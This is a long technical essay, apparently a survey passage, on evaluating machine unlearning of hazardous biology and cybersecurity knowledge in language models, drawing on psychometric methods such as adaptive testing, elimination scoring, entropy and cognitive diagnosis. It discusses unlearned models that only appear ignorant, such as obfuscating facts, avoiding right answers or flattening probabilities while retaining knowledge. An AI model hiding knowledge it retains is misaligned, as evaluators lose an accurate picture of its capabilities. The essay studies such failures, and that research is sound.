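Schools deal with this problem by giving weak pupils an easier exam, a practice called out-of-level testing. A twelve-year-old who reads like an eight-year-old, for example, may sit the paper for eight-year-olds. Lord (1980), in *Applications of Item Response Theory To Practical Testing Problems*, devotes a chapter to the relative efficiency of two tests, the ratio of the information they provide at a given ability. Replacing the 1,273 questions with ones three units easier would give 27 times as much information about a weak model at b − 3, and the standard error would fall from 0.37 to 0.07. At b − 5, it would fall from 2.45 to 0.17.

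Making a four-option exam very easy also makes it less precise for stronger test-takers. A question measures ability most precisely when it is slightly easier than the test-taker's ability, so that they answer it correctly about 68% of the time. A model with ability b would score 96% on the easier exam, and its standard error would double from 0.07 to 0.15. An examiner should therefore ideally give the original model the harder exam and the unlearned model the easier one. Their raw scores would no longer be comparable, so the examiner would have to put both sets of questions on one scale of ability. Li, Tang and colleagues did this for separately calibrated groups of questions by having the same language models answer all of them.

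An adaptive test adjusts its difficulty to the test-taker. It estimates ability after each answer and picks the next question from those that give the most information at that estimate, so weak test-takers soon receive easy questions. The best evidence that this helps with language models comes from Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They tested six models on six benchmarks at many points during training, as the models went from near-random output to competence. They measured how erratically the score moved from one point to the next, relative to its overall gain.

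| Way of testing | Erratic movement, 10 questions | Erratic movement, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions, plain accuracy | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random questions, IRT ability | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive questions, IRT ability | 10.7 | 4.9 |

With 500 questions, IRT scoring alone brought no improvement, while choosing suitable questions halved the noise. This fits the theory that tests lose precision at the floor because their questions are too hard. With ten questions per test, the adaptive scores also predicted a model's rank on a second benchmark of the same skill with an average error of 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for plain accuracy. With 500 questions, the errors were 8.3 and 9.1 places.

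These results are weaker evidence for adaptive testing near chance than for adaptive testing in general. Hofmann and colleagues use the two-parameter model, which assumes that a very weak language model almost never answers correctly. On the HellaSwag benchmark, they report needing only about 20 questions to reach their target precision for a weak language model early in training, compared with more than 80 midway through. But HellaSwag has four options per question, so accounting for guessing would probably increase the number needed early in training.

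Li, Tang and colleagues' adaptive test does allow for guessing. It gives between 30 and 500 questions and stops once the standard error is small enough. On HellaSwag, it used only 41 questions, and its ability estimates differed by an average of 0.157 units from those calculated from all 5,600. But they had excluded the weakest models, so this result does not show how the method performs at chance. An adaptive test can also only use easy questions if its question bank contains them.

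Testers can also remove the options and have people write the answer, which lowers the score they can get by guessing. In another Duolingo task, test-takers type the missing letters of a word in a sentence, and Sharpnack and Lo set c to zero because the exact letters are so hard to guess. These questions had an average discrimination of about 1.2, compared with about 0.25 for the yes-or-no word task. Since information depends on the square of discrimination, a typical typed question gave more than twenty times as much information at its best point. The two tasks test different things, so the answer format accounts for only some of this gap.

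Questions that require a written answer are usually harder than the same questions with options, which reduces the gain in precision. If removing the options raised the difficulty by one unit, the model five units below b would be six units below the new difficulty. Its standard error on 1,273 questions would rise from 0.34 to 0.56, still far below the 2.45 of the four-option exam. Someone would also have to judge whether each written answer is right.

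### An easier exam on hazardous knowledge

It is less obvious what to put in an easier version of WMDP than in an easier school test. School subjects have a natural order, so a pupil who fails at fractions can be tested on addition instead.

Using elementary biology questions, such as introductory ones about how viruses reproduce, to estimate hazardous knowledge would overestimate it whenever unlearning had worked well. Developers want an unlearned model to keep elementary knowledge, so a model that answers these questions well may still have lost every hazardous fact. Out-of-level testing assumes that the same ability underlies performance on easy and hard questions, but unlearning is meant to break that link.

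Test writers could also keep the same facts and make the wrong options less plausible. More models would then choose correctly, but some would do so by elimination, without knowing the fact. If every test-taker could rule out two of the four options, c would rise from 0.25 to 0.5, and a question at θ = b would lose almost half its information.

It is better to test hazardous material that most models know, such as facts repeated in many sources. Examiners could find suitable questions by giving the exam to a range of ordinary models and keeping the questions that even the weaker models answer correctly. A low score on these questions would be stronger evidence that the knowledge was removed. For example, if a model scored 25.5% on questions three units easier than WMDP's, its estimated ability under the three-parameter model would be eight units below b for the WMDP questions, and it would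 be expected to know about 0.03% of the WMDP answers.

This inference assumes that unlearning preserves the order of difficulty. A method may work best on widely repeated facts, because they appear many times in the forget set, and leave rarer ones intact. The model could then fail the easy exam and still answer some of the hard questions. Examiners can test the assumption by checking whether the unlearned model's correct answers are mainly on questions that ordinary models usually answer correctly, though near chance they would need many questions to see a pattern. Widely known facts are also less useful to an attacker than rare ones, so a high score on the easy exam would be less alarming than the same score on WMDP.

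A simpler version needs no new questions, because the examiner keeps only those the model answered correctly before unlearning. Zephyr-7B answered about 811 biology questions correctly before RMU. If it either knew an answer or guessed, it knew roughly 657 of those answers, and it still knew roughly 105 answers after RMU. If all 105 were among the 657, its expected score on the 811 questions would be about 34.7%, which is easier to distinguish from chance. The comparison would be misleading if the model's guesses favoured the same letters before and after unlearning, so the examiner should reorder the options between the two tests.

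Easier questions measure the knowledge a model displays more precisely, but a model whose knowledge is suppressed may display none of it at any difficulty. If RMU disrupts the processing of every text about dangerous viruses, the model will fail the easy questions along with the hard ones, and the estimate of its ability will be precise but far too low.

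## Using wrong answers, option probabilities and scores below chance

Right-or-wrong scoring records only whether the model's first choice was correct. It discards which wrong option the model chose, how it ranked the others and how confident it was. Psychometricians have worked since the 1950s on ways to use this information, partly because it is most useful for assessing weak students. Their methods suit language models because software can read the probability of every option without extra prompts.

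### Partial knowledge and elimination scoring

A test-taker with partial knowledge cannot identify the right answer but can rule out some of the wrong ones. Suppose an unlearned model can rule out one wrong option on 20% of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions and knows nothing else. It gets a third of those questions right and a quarter of the rest, so it scores 26.7%. Most examiners would call that chance, since it is only 1.4 standard errors above 25%, but the model has relevant information on about 255 questions.

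In 1953, the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed having students cross out every option they believe to be wrong. On a four-option question, they gain a point for each wrong option they cross out and lose three for crossing out the right one. Crossing out one option at random gains nothing on average, because it gains one point three times out of four and loses three points the fourth time. A student who knows the answer gets 3, one who knows nothing and leaves the question blank gets 0, and one who crosses out only the right answer gets −3. Unlike ordinary marking, this score therefore separates ignorance from misinformation.

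Bradhard, in *Use of the coombs elimination procedure in classroom tests*, tried the procedure on 29 statistics students and calculated separate indices of guessing and partial knowledge from the results. Studies of this kind have generally found that scores become more reliable but hardly any better at predicting other outcomes. *A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests* (1997) found that no method was consistently best, because the results depended on the test's content. *Modeling partial knowledge on multiple-choice items using elimination testing* provides an IRT model for the eliminations, so examiners can also estimate ability from them.

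A rough version for language models needs no new instructions, because the model already ranks all four letters under the letter rule, and the examiner can treat the lowest-ranked one as the option it eliminated. The table shows what this would reveal about the model in the example, assuming it ranks any option it can rule out last and orders the others randomly.

| Measure | Blind guessing | This model | Standard errors from chance |
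|---|---|---|---|
| First-ranked letter is correct | 25% | 26.7% | 1.4 |
| Average rank of the correct letter | 2.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Last-ranked letter is wrong | 75% | 80% | 4.1 |

Ruling out an option raises the chance that the first letter is correct by 1/12 (from 1/4 to 1/3) and the chance that the last letter is wrong by 1/4 (from 3/4 to 1). For a model that knows 5% of the answers outright and guesses the rest, the order is reversed, and the three measures give 3.1, 2.4 and 1.0 standard errors. An examiner should therefore choose the measure in advance or correct for having tried several. Clues in the wording may also produce a positive result.

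Bechger, Maris and colleagues (2003), in *The Nedelsky Model For Multiple Choice Items*, model a test-taker who eliminates the options they recognise as wrong, then guesses among the rest. Each wrong option has its own difficulty, and the probability of recognising it as wrong follows the one-parameter IRT formula. The test-taker never eliminates the right answer. The paper shows that recording which options were eliminated gives at least as much information about ability as recording which option was chosen, which in turn gives at least as much as recording only whether the answer was right.

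Suppose a model has a 5% chance of recognising each wrong option, so that its expected score is 26.3%, close to chance. By the formulas of Bechger and colleagues, a list of the options it eliminated would give about 160 times as much information about its ability as its right and wrong answers. On 1,273 questions, the standard error of its estimated ability would be 0.07 instead of 0.94. This calculation assumes that the model lists exactly the options it has ruled out. A ranking provides less information because it always puts some option last, even if the model had no reason to.

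### Scoring the probabilities

In the early 1960s, the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti and several others independently proposed asking students for a probability on every option. They looked for scoring rules that give students the best average score only if they state what they believe. One such rule awards the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. A student who puts 25% on each of four options scores −1.39. The score rises to −1.10 if the student rules out a wrong option and divides the probability equally among the other three.

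Students may exaggerate their confidence if the scoring rule rewards it, but with a language model the software reads the probabilities directly. In the ideal case, this removes luck from the score. If the model with partial knowledge gave equal probability to every option it could not rule out, it would score exactly −1.10 on 255 questions and −1.39 on the others. Under the letter rule, luck affects the score because the model has to choose a single option.

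Real models can have preferences unrelated to the subject, such as favoring one answer letter. Suppose a model with no knowledge of the subject always puts 40% on D and 20% on each of the other letters. If the correct letters are evenly spread, its score averages −1.44, which is 0.05 below the score for putting 25% on every option. The partial knowledge in the example is worth only 0.06 per question on average, so this letter preference would nearly hide it. The examiner can remove the preference by asking each question four times, with each option in a different position each time, and averaging each option's probabilities.

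Overconfidence is harder to correct. An ignorant model that put 97% on a random option and 1% on each of the others would average −3.46. A very low score on this rule therefore shows that the model is confident and often wrong, not that it has no opinion.

### Which wrong option a model chooses

Bock's *Estimating item parameters and latent ability* (1972) introduced the nominal response model, which gives every option its own curve. The probability of choosing option k is

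P(k) = exp(a_k θ + d_k) / Σ exp(a_j θ + d_j)

with the sum running over all the options. The slope a_k sets how the option's appeal changes with ability, and d_k is its appeal at θ = 0. A wrong option that attracts people with half-knowledge has a higher slope than one that attracts people with none, so choosing it is evidence of greater ability.

Bock fitted the model to twenty vocabulary questions. It was substantially more precise than right-or-wrong scoring for people below the median and about equally precise for those above it. Able people rarely choose wrong options, so their errors add little information. In 1976, David Thissen applied the model to Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning with patterns, hoping to improve scoring at the lower end. Michael Levine, Fritz Drasgow and their co-workers later used a more flexible method on an arithmetic test for US military recruits and found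 moderate gains in information from low ability up to slightly above average.

The size of the gain depends on the questions. In the theory of Bechger and colleagues, the choice among wrong options adds nothing if they are all equally hard to rule out. In their example with unequal options, it adds only a little.

The gain looks larger with language models. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted a version of Bock's model to 189 language models and 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks. In one astronomy question, the answer is the Sun, and the wrong option "Saturn" attracts models with partial knowledge. Recording which wrong option a model preferred increased the average information per question by 101%. Ranking the models by their wrong answers alone gave a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking from all the data, compared with 0.98 for right-or-wrong scoring.

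Fei and colleagues had to adapt Bock's model before it worked well. They compared several estimates of ability with human preferences among 48 of the language models in open-ended conversation.

| Estimate of ability | Rank correlation with human preferences |
|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 0.87 |
| Bock's model, chosen option only | 0.83 |
| Bock's model, option probabilities | 0.77 |
| Adapted model | 0.92 |

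Bock's original model did worse than plain accuracy, and giving it the full probabilities made it worse still. The adapted model adds a sharpness parameter for each language model, which spreads out or concentrates that model's probabilities without changing their order. It also estimates each language model's preference for particular letters and a fallback pattern that takes over as questions become too hard. The simpler models' ability estimates evidently included some of these effects.

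If an unlearning method flattened a language model's probabilities but left the right answer slightly ahead on most questions, the adapted model could fit the flatness as low sharpness and still give a high estimate of ability. That estimate would be correct, because anyone who took the top letter would still get most answers right. But Fei and colleagues fit one sharpness value for each model across all its questions, and unlearning might flatten only the probabilities on hazardous subjects. An examiner would therefore need to fit a separate value for WMDP.

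The curves for wrong options can also be unstable. Smith, Kazmi and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing item response theory models for ranking incorrect response options*, used Bock's model to rank the wrong options on widely used tests. The rankings differed noticeably between data sets, even though each contained more than 9,000 sets of answers. They suspect this is because some options are chosen so rarely that even a large sample contains few examples of them.

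Nobody appears to have applied elimination scoring, de Finetti-style probability scoring or a nominal response model to an unlearned model. The 189 models in the largest study had not undergone unlearning. Unlearning studies have used simpler tools: an added "I don't know" option and a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability across the options. Applying the older methods would require little new computing, but researchers would have to save the four probabilities for each question instead of just the accuracy.

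### Scores below chance

Clinical psychologists use scores below chance to detect people who feign memory loss. They show a patient a series of pictures, and later ask which picture in each of several pairs the patient saw before. Someone with no memory of the pictures gets about half right by guessing. On 50 such questions, a guesser has less than a 2% chance of getting 17 or fewer right. A patient who scores that low is probably choosing wrong answers deliberately, which requires remembering the pictures.

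Some unlearned models also score well below 25% on four-option questions. A model that scores 16.8% would get 214 of the 1,273 biology questions right, while random guessing would average 318, a gap of nearly seven standard errors. If the model never gets the right answer on a share m of the questions and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is (1 − m)/4, so m is 1 − 0.168/0.25, or about 33%. On that third of the questions, the model either avoided the right answer or gave answers that could not be scored.

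One-third is a minimum, because any questions the model answers correctly from knowledge raise its score, and it then needs more misses to bring the score back down. If it answered 5% of the questions correctly from knowledge, m would be 48%. Correct answers and misses can also cancel out, leaving a score near 25% even though the model still has some of the knowledge.

A score below chance is weaker evidence of knowledge in a language model than in a patient, because the model may be misinformed. *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing* (1980) analyses six ways of answering and scoring multiple-choice tests. Under all six, misinformation leads to a lower expected score than complete ignorance. Question writers also try to make wrong options attractive to people who do not know the answer. On one five-option exam, candidates facing questions far too hard for them got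 about 15% right instead of the 20% expected from guessing.

Examiners can separate avoidance from misinformation by looking at where the right answer falls in the model's ranking. If the model recognises the right answer on the 33% of questions and ranks it last, choosing the lowest-ranked option would be right on all of those questions and a quarter of the others, or 50% overall. If the model is instead drawn to a wrong option on those questions and ranks the other three at random, choosing the lowest-ranked option would be right only 28% of the time overall. A model could also have learned to put the right answer second, so the examiner should count how often the right answer falls in each of the four places. Nobody appears to have published such a count for an unlearned model.

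An attacker could use the reversed ranking too. A model that scores 16.8% through avoidance is therefore less safe than one that guesses and scores 25%. An early proposal in an online discussion of unlearning benchmarks penalised scores on both sides of 25% for this kind of reason. If x is accuracy on the subject to be forgotten, the forgetting score is the smaller of

(1 − x)/0.75 and x/0.25.

It is 1 at chance and falls to 0 at both 0% and 100%. A model that scores 16.8% gets 0.67, the same as one that scores 49.6%. If the first model guesses on some questions and puts the right answer last on all the others, 49.6% is also the accuracy, before rounding, that an attacker would reach by reversing its ranking. Under the same condition, the match holds for every score below chance. Atil and colleagues, who set negative chance-corrected scores to zero, would treat 16.8% as complete forgetting.

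The proposal gives the same penalty to a model that avoids right answers and a model that produces nonsense. Its author also suggested training a linear probe on the activations to catch a model that knows the right answer but gives a wrong one.

### Answers in the wrong format

A model that guesses on about two-thirds of the questions and writes nonsense on the rest would score 16.8% if an examiner marks its written answers and counts nonsense as wrong, even if it neither knows nor avoids the correct answers. Its accuracy on answers with a readable letter would be 25%. A report that gives the number of unreadable answers, the number of refusals and the accuracy on the rest would let readers tell this case from avoidance.

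The letter rule hides the problem because it always produces a choice. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) investigated why two small models, Zephyr-7B and Llama3-8B, made such choices after unlearning on the biology part of WMDP. They added a fifth option, E, "I don't know". Models unlearned by gradient ascent and related methods chose it far more often than the others, which looked like an admission of ignorance.

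They then replaced the text with "I like the weather in California", and the same models went on choosing E at similar rates. When they moved the added option to a random position, the preference disappeared:

| Method | Chose "I don't know" | Chose the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 19.2% | 17.7% |
| SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO | 20.8% | 19.9% |
| Blind choice among five | 20% | 20% |

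So the models had been avoiding the letters A to D, whatever the options contained. Gu and colleagues also found that these models put most of their first-token probability on a few tokens, often rare or irrelevant ones. This agrees with the example from Fan and colleagues, in which NPO made all four letters far less likely than the tokens of a malformed answer.

Any method that uses option probabilities can mislead when a model puts little probability on the answer letters. Researchers normally rescale the probabilities of the four letters so that they add up to one. This loses little information in ordinary models, and Fei and colleagues report that only 0.56% of the probability fell outside the answer letters. In a model damaged by gradient ascent, the four letters together may have only a tiny share of the probability, and a flat distribution over them would then be weak evidence of what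 the model knows. An examiner should report the total probability of the letters before interpreting any one of them.

RMU causes a milder form of instability. The model unlearned with RMU chose "I don't know" on 8.8% of the questions, compared with 3.3% for the original. But small changes in prompt format moved that rate much more after RMU, with a standard deviation of 12.1 instead of 1.1. A single run with one prompt could therefore overstate or understate how often the model usually chooses "I don't know".

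### Confident errors and uncertainty

Accuracy also doesn't distinguish a model that is confidently wrong from one that has no idea. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) use this difference to define unlearning in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*. They say that a method obfuscates when it adds false or irrelevant information to hide a fact. The original fact is still in the model, which may give it when a question excludes the false answers. True unlearning, by their definition, leaves the model as uncertain about the fact as one trained without it.

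They measure uncertainty by entropy,

H = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the probability of each option. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of one option, and reaches its maximum when all are equally likely. The maximum is 1.61 for five options and 0.69 for a yes-or-no question.

Their tests concern facts about people, such as where the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach was born. They unlearned ten people from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two at a time, and asked three kinds of question. Open questions show whether the model gives an answer or says it has no information. Yes-or-no questions contain either the true answer or a false one. Multiple-choice questions have five options, so chance is 20%. The options are the true answer, one false answer that the obfuscating method had used in training, and three false answers that it had not.

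They also propose a method, DF-MCQ, which trains the model to give every answer option equal probability. For each person to be forgotten, the model writes 20 passages and then 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions based on them. The forget loss uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the model's probabilities for the option letters are from equal. Nobody has to mark the correct answers, because the target is the same whichever option is correct. The retain loss keeps the model's answers about 100 celebrities close to its original ones.

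Sun and colleagues compared DF-MCQ with WHP+, which trains the model on passages about other people with the target's name inserted.

| Model | Accuracy on the person | Entropy (maximum 1.61) | Open questions refused | Accuracy on related facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.3% | 0.18 | 0% | 76.7% |
| WHP+ | 36.7% | 1.10 | 9.2% | 73.1% |
| DF-MCQ | 18.9% | 1.61 | 92.7% | 63.2% |

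On open questions, WHP+ had looked fairly successful because the model gave wrong answers, such as New York City for the birthplace of an Italian humanist. When shown five options, the model again got some of the answers right. Results also varied widely around the average accuracy of 36.7%. For one pair of people, accuracy fell from 100% to 18.2%, and for another it rose from 48.7% to 71.8%.

WHP+ had a different fault on the yes-or-no questions. The model answered "yes" to every question about the people targeted for unlearning, so it got all the true statements right and all the false ones wrong. Its entropy was between 0.43 and 0.48, well below the maximum. Anyone who tested only the true statements would have concluded that unlearning had removed nothing.

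After DF-MCQ, entropy on these questions was about 0.65. The model output "yes" for 78% of the true answers, and for 58% and 66% of two sets of false ones. This could indicate a little remaining knowledge, but only 23 questions had true answers, so the standard error is about nine percentage points and the evidence is weak either way. Sun and colleagues attribute what remains to ordinary clues, such as a name that suggests a nationality.

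### A flat distribution as a training target

A flat distribution is good evidence of ignorance if the model wasn't trained to produce it. DF-MCQ trains for it directly, in the same format as the multiple-choice test, so an entropy of 1.61 mainly shows that the training worked. The model could learn to flatten its answers whenever the person's name appears, while keeping the facts. The retain loss already requires it to distinguish the people it is meant to forget from others. The same problem arises when a model is trained against a test of its internal states.

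The refusals are less independent as evidence than they appear, because Sun and colleagues used refusal to choose their settings. After each round of training, they asked the model for a passage about the person and adjusted the learning rate until it refused. DF-MCQ does not train the model on refusals, and they present the refusals as a sign that the knowledge has gone. The method also led a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to refuse 88% of the open questions, although this took more trainable parameters.

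The yes-or-no results are better evidence, since DF-MCQ does not train on that format. If the model had only learned to flatten the probabilities of the five option letters, it might have answered "yes" and "no" as confidently as before. Instead it was uncertain, both about false answers that had appeared as options in training and about new ones. This suggests that the effect is not confined to the multiple-choice format, but the model may still have learned a broader rule that makes it uncertain about anything following the person's name.

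Entropy can also be high when a model has complete knowledge of the answers. If a model gave the right option 22% and each of the other four 19.5% on every question, its entropy would still round to 1.61, but it would score 100% under the letter rule. With 18% on the right option and 20.5% on each of the others, its entropy would round to the same figure, but it would score zero. The actual accuracy of 18.9% on 238 questions is close to the chance level of 20%, which rules out a consistent lean toward or away from the right option. Entropy therefore has to be read alongside accuracy, which is easy because both come from the same probabilities.

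A model that lacks the relevant knowledge may not give every option equal probability. One that had never read about Wattenbach would probably still favour a German town over a Spanish one because of his name. Under Sun and colleagues' own definition, successful unlearning should reproduce that preference, but DF-MCQ raised entropy to its maximum, to two decimal places, for all five pairs. Sun and colleagues had no model trained without text about these people to compare against.

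It is also uncertain whether the method would work on WMDP. A birthplace is one fact attached to one name, and the training questions can cover most of what the model has learned about one person. Hazardous biology consists of many connected facts without a common name, and a model may be able to infer one from others. DF-MCQ already lowered accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on related facts that the model was supposed to keep. The loss could be larger in a subject where the knowledge to remove overlaps more with the knowledge to keep.

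## Ability estimates and skill profiles for language models

A model can score near chance overall even if unlearning left one skill intact. Suppose a four-option cybersecurity exam covers fourteen skills equally, and a model knows everything about one of them and guesses on the other thirteen. It scores 30.4% on average. If the intact skill accounts for only 2.5% of the questions, the average falls to 26.9%, which many examiners would accept as chance. An attacker who needs only that skill would still get as much help from this model as from the original.

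### Cognitive diagnosis

Teachers face a similar problem when two pupils with the same mark lack different skills. Cognitive diagnosis is a family of statistical methods that estimate mastery of each skill separately. These methods need a record of who answered which questions correctly and a table, called the Q-matrix, with a 1 wherever a question tests a skill.

| Question | Whisking | Oven temperature |
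|---|---|---|
| How long should you beat egg whites? | 1 | 0 |
| How hot should the oven be for a meringue? | 0 | 1 |
| Why did this meringue come out flat and brown? | 1 | 1 |

A pupil who gets only the first question right probably knows how to whisk but not how to set the oven. If every question tested a single skill, the estimate of a pupil's mastery would be little more than their accuracy on that skill's questions. The statistical model becomes useful when questions test several skills, because a wrong answer then has more than one possible cause, and the pupil's other answers help identify which one is responsible.

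### The UNCD benchmark

*Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (Lang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applied cognitive diagnosis to unlearning in a method called UNCD. ATT&CK, a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE, groups hacking techniques by the attacker's aim, such as "reconnaissance" (studying a target) or "collection" (gathering data from a computer already broken into). UNCD treats fourteen of these aims as skills.

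GPT-4o wrote about 26,000 easy four-option questions, each on one technique, and about 8,000 harder ones that describe an attack and test 2.1 techniques on average. Seven doctoral students in computer science checked them. About 2,000 more questions cover ordinary computer science knowledge that the models should retain.

The forget set came from a different source, published reports on cyber attacks. This avoids a weakness of WMDP's biology part, whose forget set includes the papers used to write its questions. GPT-4o rated each report from 0 to 5 for offensive detail. Reports rated 5 went into the forget set and those rated below 2 into the retain set.

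Cognitive diagnosis needs many test-takers, but Lang and colleagues had only two models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They applied eight unlearning methods to each model and saved four copies, or checkpoints, during each run. They treated each checkpoint and the original model as separate test-takers, which gave them 33 per model.

Their neural diagnosis predicts the probability of a right answer as

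σ( f( (θ − β) ⊙ q ) )

where θ lists the student's mastery of each skill, β lists the question's difficulty on each skill, and q is the question's row in the Q-matrix. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, which removes the skills that the question does not test. The function f is a neural network whose output rises with mastery, and σ converts the result into a probability. A second version, the graph diagnosis, also uses links between similar students.

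The third diagnosis, a few-shot method, needs no training. GPT-4o reads a few of the student's answers and rates each skill good, fair or bad, scored as 1, 0 and −1. The method uses 100 questions, compared with about 5,000 for the neural diagnosis and 2,500 for the graph diagnosis.

### Results for eight methods

Four of the eight methods are plain gradient ascent, plain NPO, RMU and task vectors. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model on the forget set, multiplies the resulting change in the weights by five and subtracts it from the original weights. The other four methods add a safeguard to gradient ascent or NPO. The safeguard is either "retain training", which is ordinary training on the retain set, or a "KL penalty", which penalizes drift from the original model's predictions on that set.

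The mastery columns average the fourteen skills and multiply by 100. Fluency is a conversation rating from 1 to 10.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Neural mastery | Graph mastery | Few-shot mastery | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 61.96% | 57.26 | 69.83 | 46 | 62.19% | 5.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 13.86% | 7.83 | 9.87 | −12 | 28.56% | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 16.81% | 21.05 | 12.25 | 21 | 59.84% | 3.97 |
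| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 56.27% | 53.91 | 68.12 | 14 | 55.70% | 1.01 |
| NPO | 29.75% | 39.98 | 50.46 | −7 | 22.95% | 1.00 |
| NPO, retain training | 50.10% | 48.02 | 67.24 | 13 | 59.96% | 5.18 |
| NPO, KL penalty | 57.39% | 48.76 | 65.97 | 15 | 56.15% | 1.03 |
| RMU | 58.68% | 55.43 | 67.43 | 36 | 61.13% | 5.39 |
| Task vector | 56.47% | 53.98 | 68.70 | 27 | 34.20% | 1.01 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 58.92% | 59.44 | 72.59 | 44 | 59.13% | 1.71 |
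| Gradient ascent | 12.26% | 16.27 | 3.67 | −10 | 24.65% | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 17.56% | 29.73 | 9.93 | 23 | 22.74% | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 52.13% | 56.04 | 71.81 | 16 | 47.02% | 1.00 |
| NPO | 9.75% | 21.48 | 3.73 | −5 | 25.51% | 1.00 |
| NPO, retain training | 27.24% | 44.10 | 45.14 | 14 | 42.81% | 1.04 |
| NPO, KL penalty | 51.77% | 56.62 | 71.90 | 17 | 49.16% | 1.00 |
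| RMU | 48.86% | 49.17 | 69.07 | 37 | 49.91% | 1.58 |
| Task vector | 27.06% | 38.90 | 27.65 | 28 | 25.80% | 1.00 |

Across the eighteen rows, accuracy correlates at 0.93 with neural mastery and 0.96 with graph mastery. Lang and colleagues present this as a sign that the diagnosis works. Such high correlations also mean that average mastery adds little to accuracy, so any further information has to come from the profile of separate skills.

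The profile is most convincing for models well above chance. Gradient ascent and NPO, each with the KL penalty, left Llama with almost the same accuracy (56.27% and 57.39%). According to the neural diagnosis, gradient ascent mainly weakened one skill, "resource development" (obtaining the servers and accounts for an attack), while NPO weakened several. A developer could use this to decide what to add to the forget set.

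RMU lowered Llama's accuracy by only about three points, although it had brought Zephyr-7B close to chance on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Lang and colleagues reused the settings chosen for Zephyr-7B, so the result is weak evidence of how well RMU would work with settings chosen for Llama.

### The surviving "collection" skill

The main example against plain accuracy is Llama after gradient ascent with retain training. Lang and colleagues report that it remained proficient in "collection" despite its 16.81% accuracy, and they conclude that accuracy gave a false sense of successful unlearning.

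This conclusion is hard to assess because 16.81% is well below chance. Answers were marked by the letter rule, so unreadable answers cannot explain the low score. Luck cannot explain it either, since a score from random guessing on 5,000 questions has a standard error of 0.6 points. Five of the sixteen unlearned models scored below 20%, and four of those five had a fluency rating of 1.00, the lowest possible.

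A damaged model that always chose the same letter could score this low if that letter was rarely the right answer. Lang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to place the right answers at random, but a language model may follow that instruction poorly. An examiner could check by counting how often each letter was correct and how often each model chose it.

The Llama model in the example still worked in general, with a fluency rating of 3.97 and a score of 59.84% on MMLU, although its score on ordinary computer science fell from 57.19% to 30.17%. If it scored 25% on "collection" and about 16% on everything else, "collection" would stand out on a chart of the skills even though the model was only guessing at those questions. The charts show estimated mastery rather than accuracy, so readers can't tell from them whether the model scored above chance on that skill.

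### Guessing and the mastery scale

The neural diagnosis formula has no guessing parameter. The network f could learn that even a student with no mastery gets 25% right, but nothing requires it to, and students who score 10% to 17% would pull its predictions below 25%.

The results suggest that it did not learn such a floor. Mistral after NPO with retain training scored 27.24%, a chance-corrected accuracy of 0.03, compared with 0.45 for the original model. Its neural mastery was still 44.10, about three-quarters of the original's 59.44. These figures do not contradict each other, because mastery is not a percentage of known answers. A reader who took the chart's mastery scores for such percentages would conclude that a model that was almost guessing had considerable knowledge.

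Models that scored far below chance have the lowest mastery estimates. A model that guessed at random would probably get a higher estimate than one that always chose a letter that was seldom correct, although neither has any knowledge of the subject.

The diagnoses also disagree. For Mistral after NPO, neural mastery is 21.48 and graph mastery is 3.73. For Llama after NPO, graph mastery is higher, at 50.46 against 39.98, so a constant difference between the scales cannot explain the disagreement. The few-shot diagnosis gives Llama a mastery of 21 after gradient ascent with retain training and only 14 after gradient ascent with the KL penalty, although the second model answered more than three times as many questions correctly. Mistral shows the same reversal.

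Some published figures are probably misprints. The table of confidence intervals gives Mistral's graph mastery after gradient ascent as 3.67, with an interval from 33.94 to 39.54. The middle of that interval is 36.7, so the decimal point may be misplaced. If 36.7 is correct, the correlation between accuracy and graph mastery falls from 0.96 to 0.93. The same table gives Llama's neural mastery after RMU as 67.43, while the main results give 55.43.

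### Synthetic students and small samples

Thirty-three students is a small sample for this kind of model, so Lang and colleagues created more by drawing random subsets of each checkpoint's answers and treating each subset as a new student. This gives the graph diagnosis more examples to train on, but it adds no information about any other unlearned model. If subsets of the same checkpoint's answers ended up in both the training and the test data, the diagnosis would look better at predicting answers than it is.

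They checked reliability by comparing pairs of students. The diagnosis does well if the student with the higher estimated mastery of a skill tends to correctly answer questions on that skill that the other student gets wrong. Plain accuracy on each skill would also do well on this check, so the check cannot show that the diagnosis measures anything more than accuracy.

The few-shot diagnosis has too few questions to describe the skills of a model that scores near chance. With 100 questions and fourteen skills, each skill gets about seven. A model that guesses has a 24% chance of getting at least three of seven right, so three or four of the fourteen skills would reach that level by luck.

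A simpler profile would be the accuracy on each skill, corrected for chance, and UNCD has enough questions for this. Its smallest skill, "lateral movement" (moving from one computer to another inside a network), has 1,002 questions, so a guesser's score has a standard error of 1.4 points. A score above 28.7% would be significantly above chance even after allowing for fourteen comparisons. If WMDP's 1,273 biology questions were divided into fourteen equal topics, a model would need about 37% on a topic to meet the same standard. A benchmark built for skill profiles therefore has to be much larger than one built for a single total.

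Lang and colleagues also used the profiles to guide a second round of unlearning. They targeted "privilege escalation" (gaining administrator rights) in four of the unlearned Llama models and "initial access" in three of the unlearned Mistral models, using GPT-4o to prepare more forget text on those skills. Estimated mastery of the targeted skills fell. In an earlier version of the paper, Lang and colleagues reported that general ability also fell slightly. They selected only models whose accuracy was well above 25%, so this procedure would have excluded the model whose "collection" skill survived unlearning.

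### FUSE and a fixed guessing parameter

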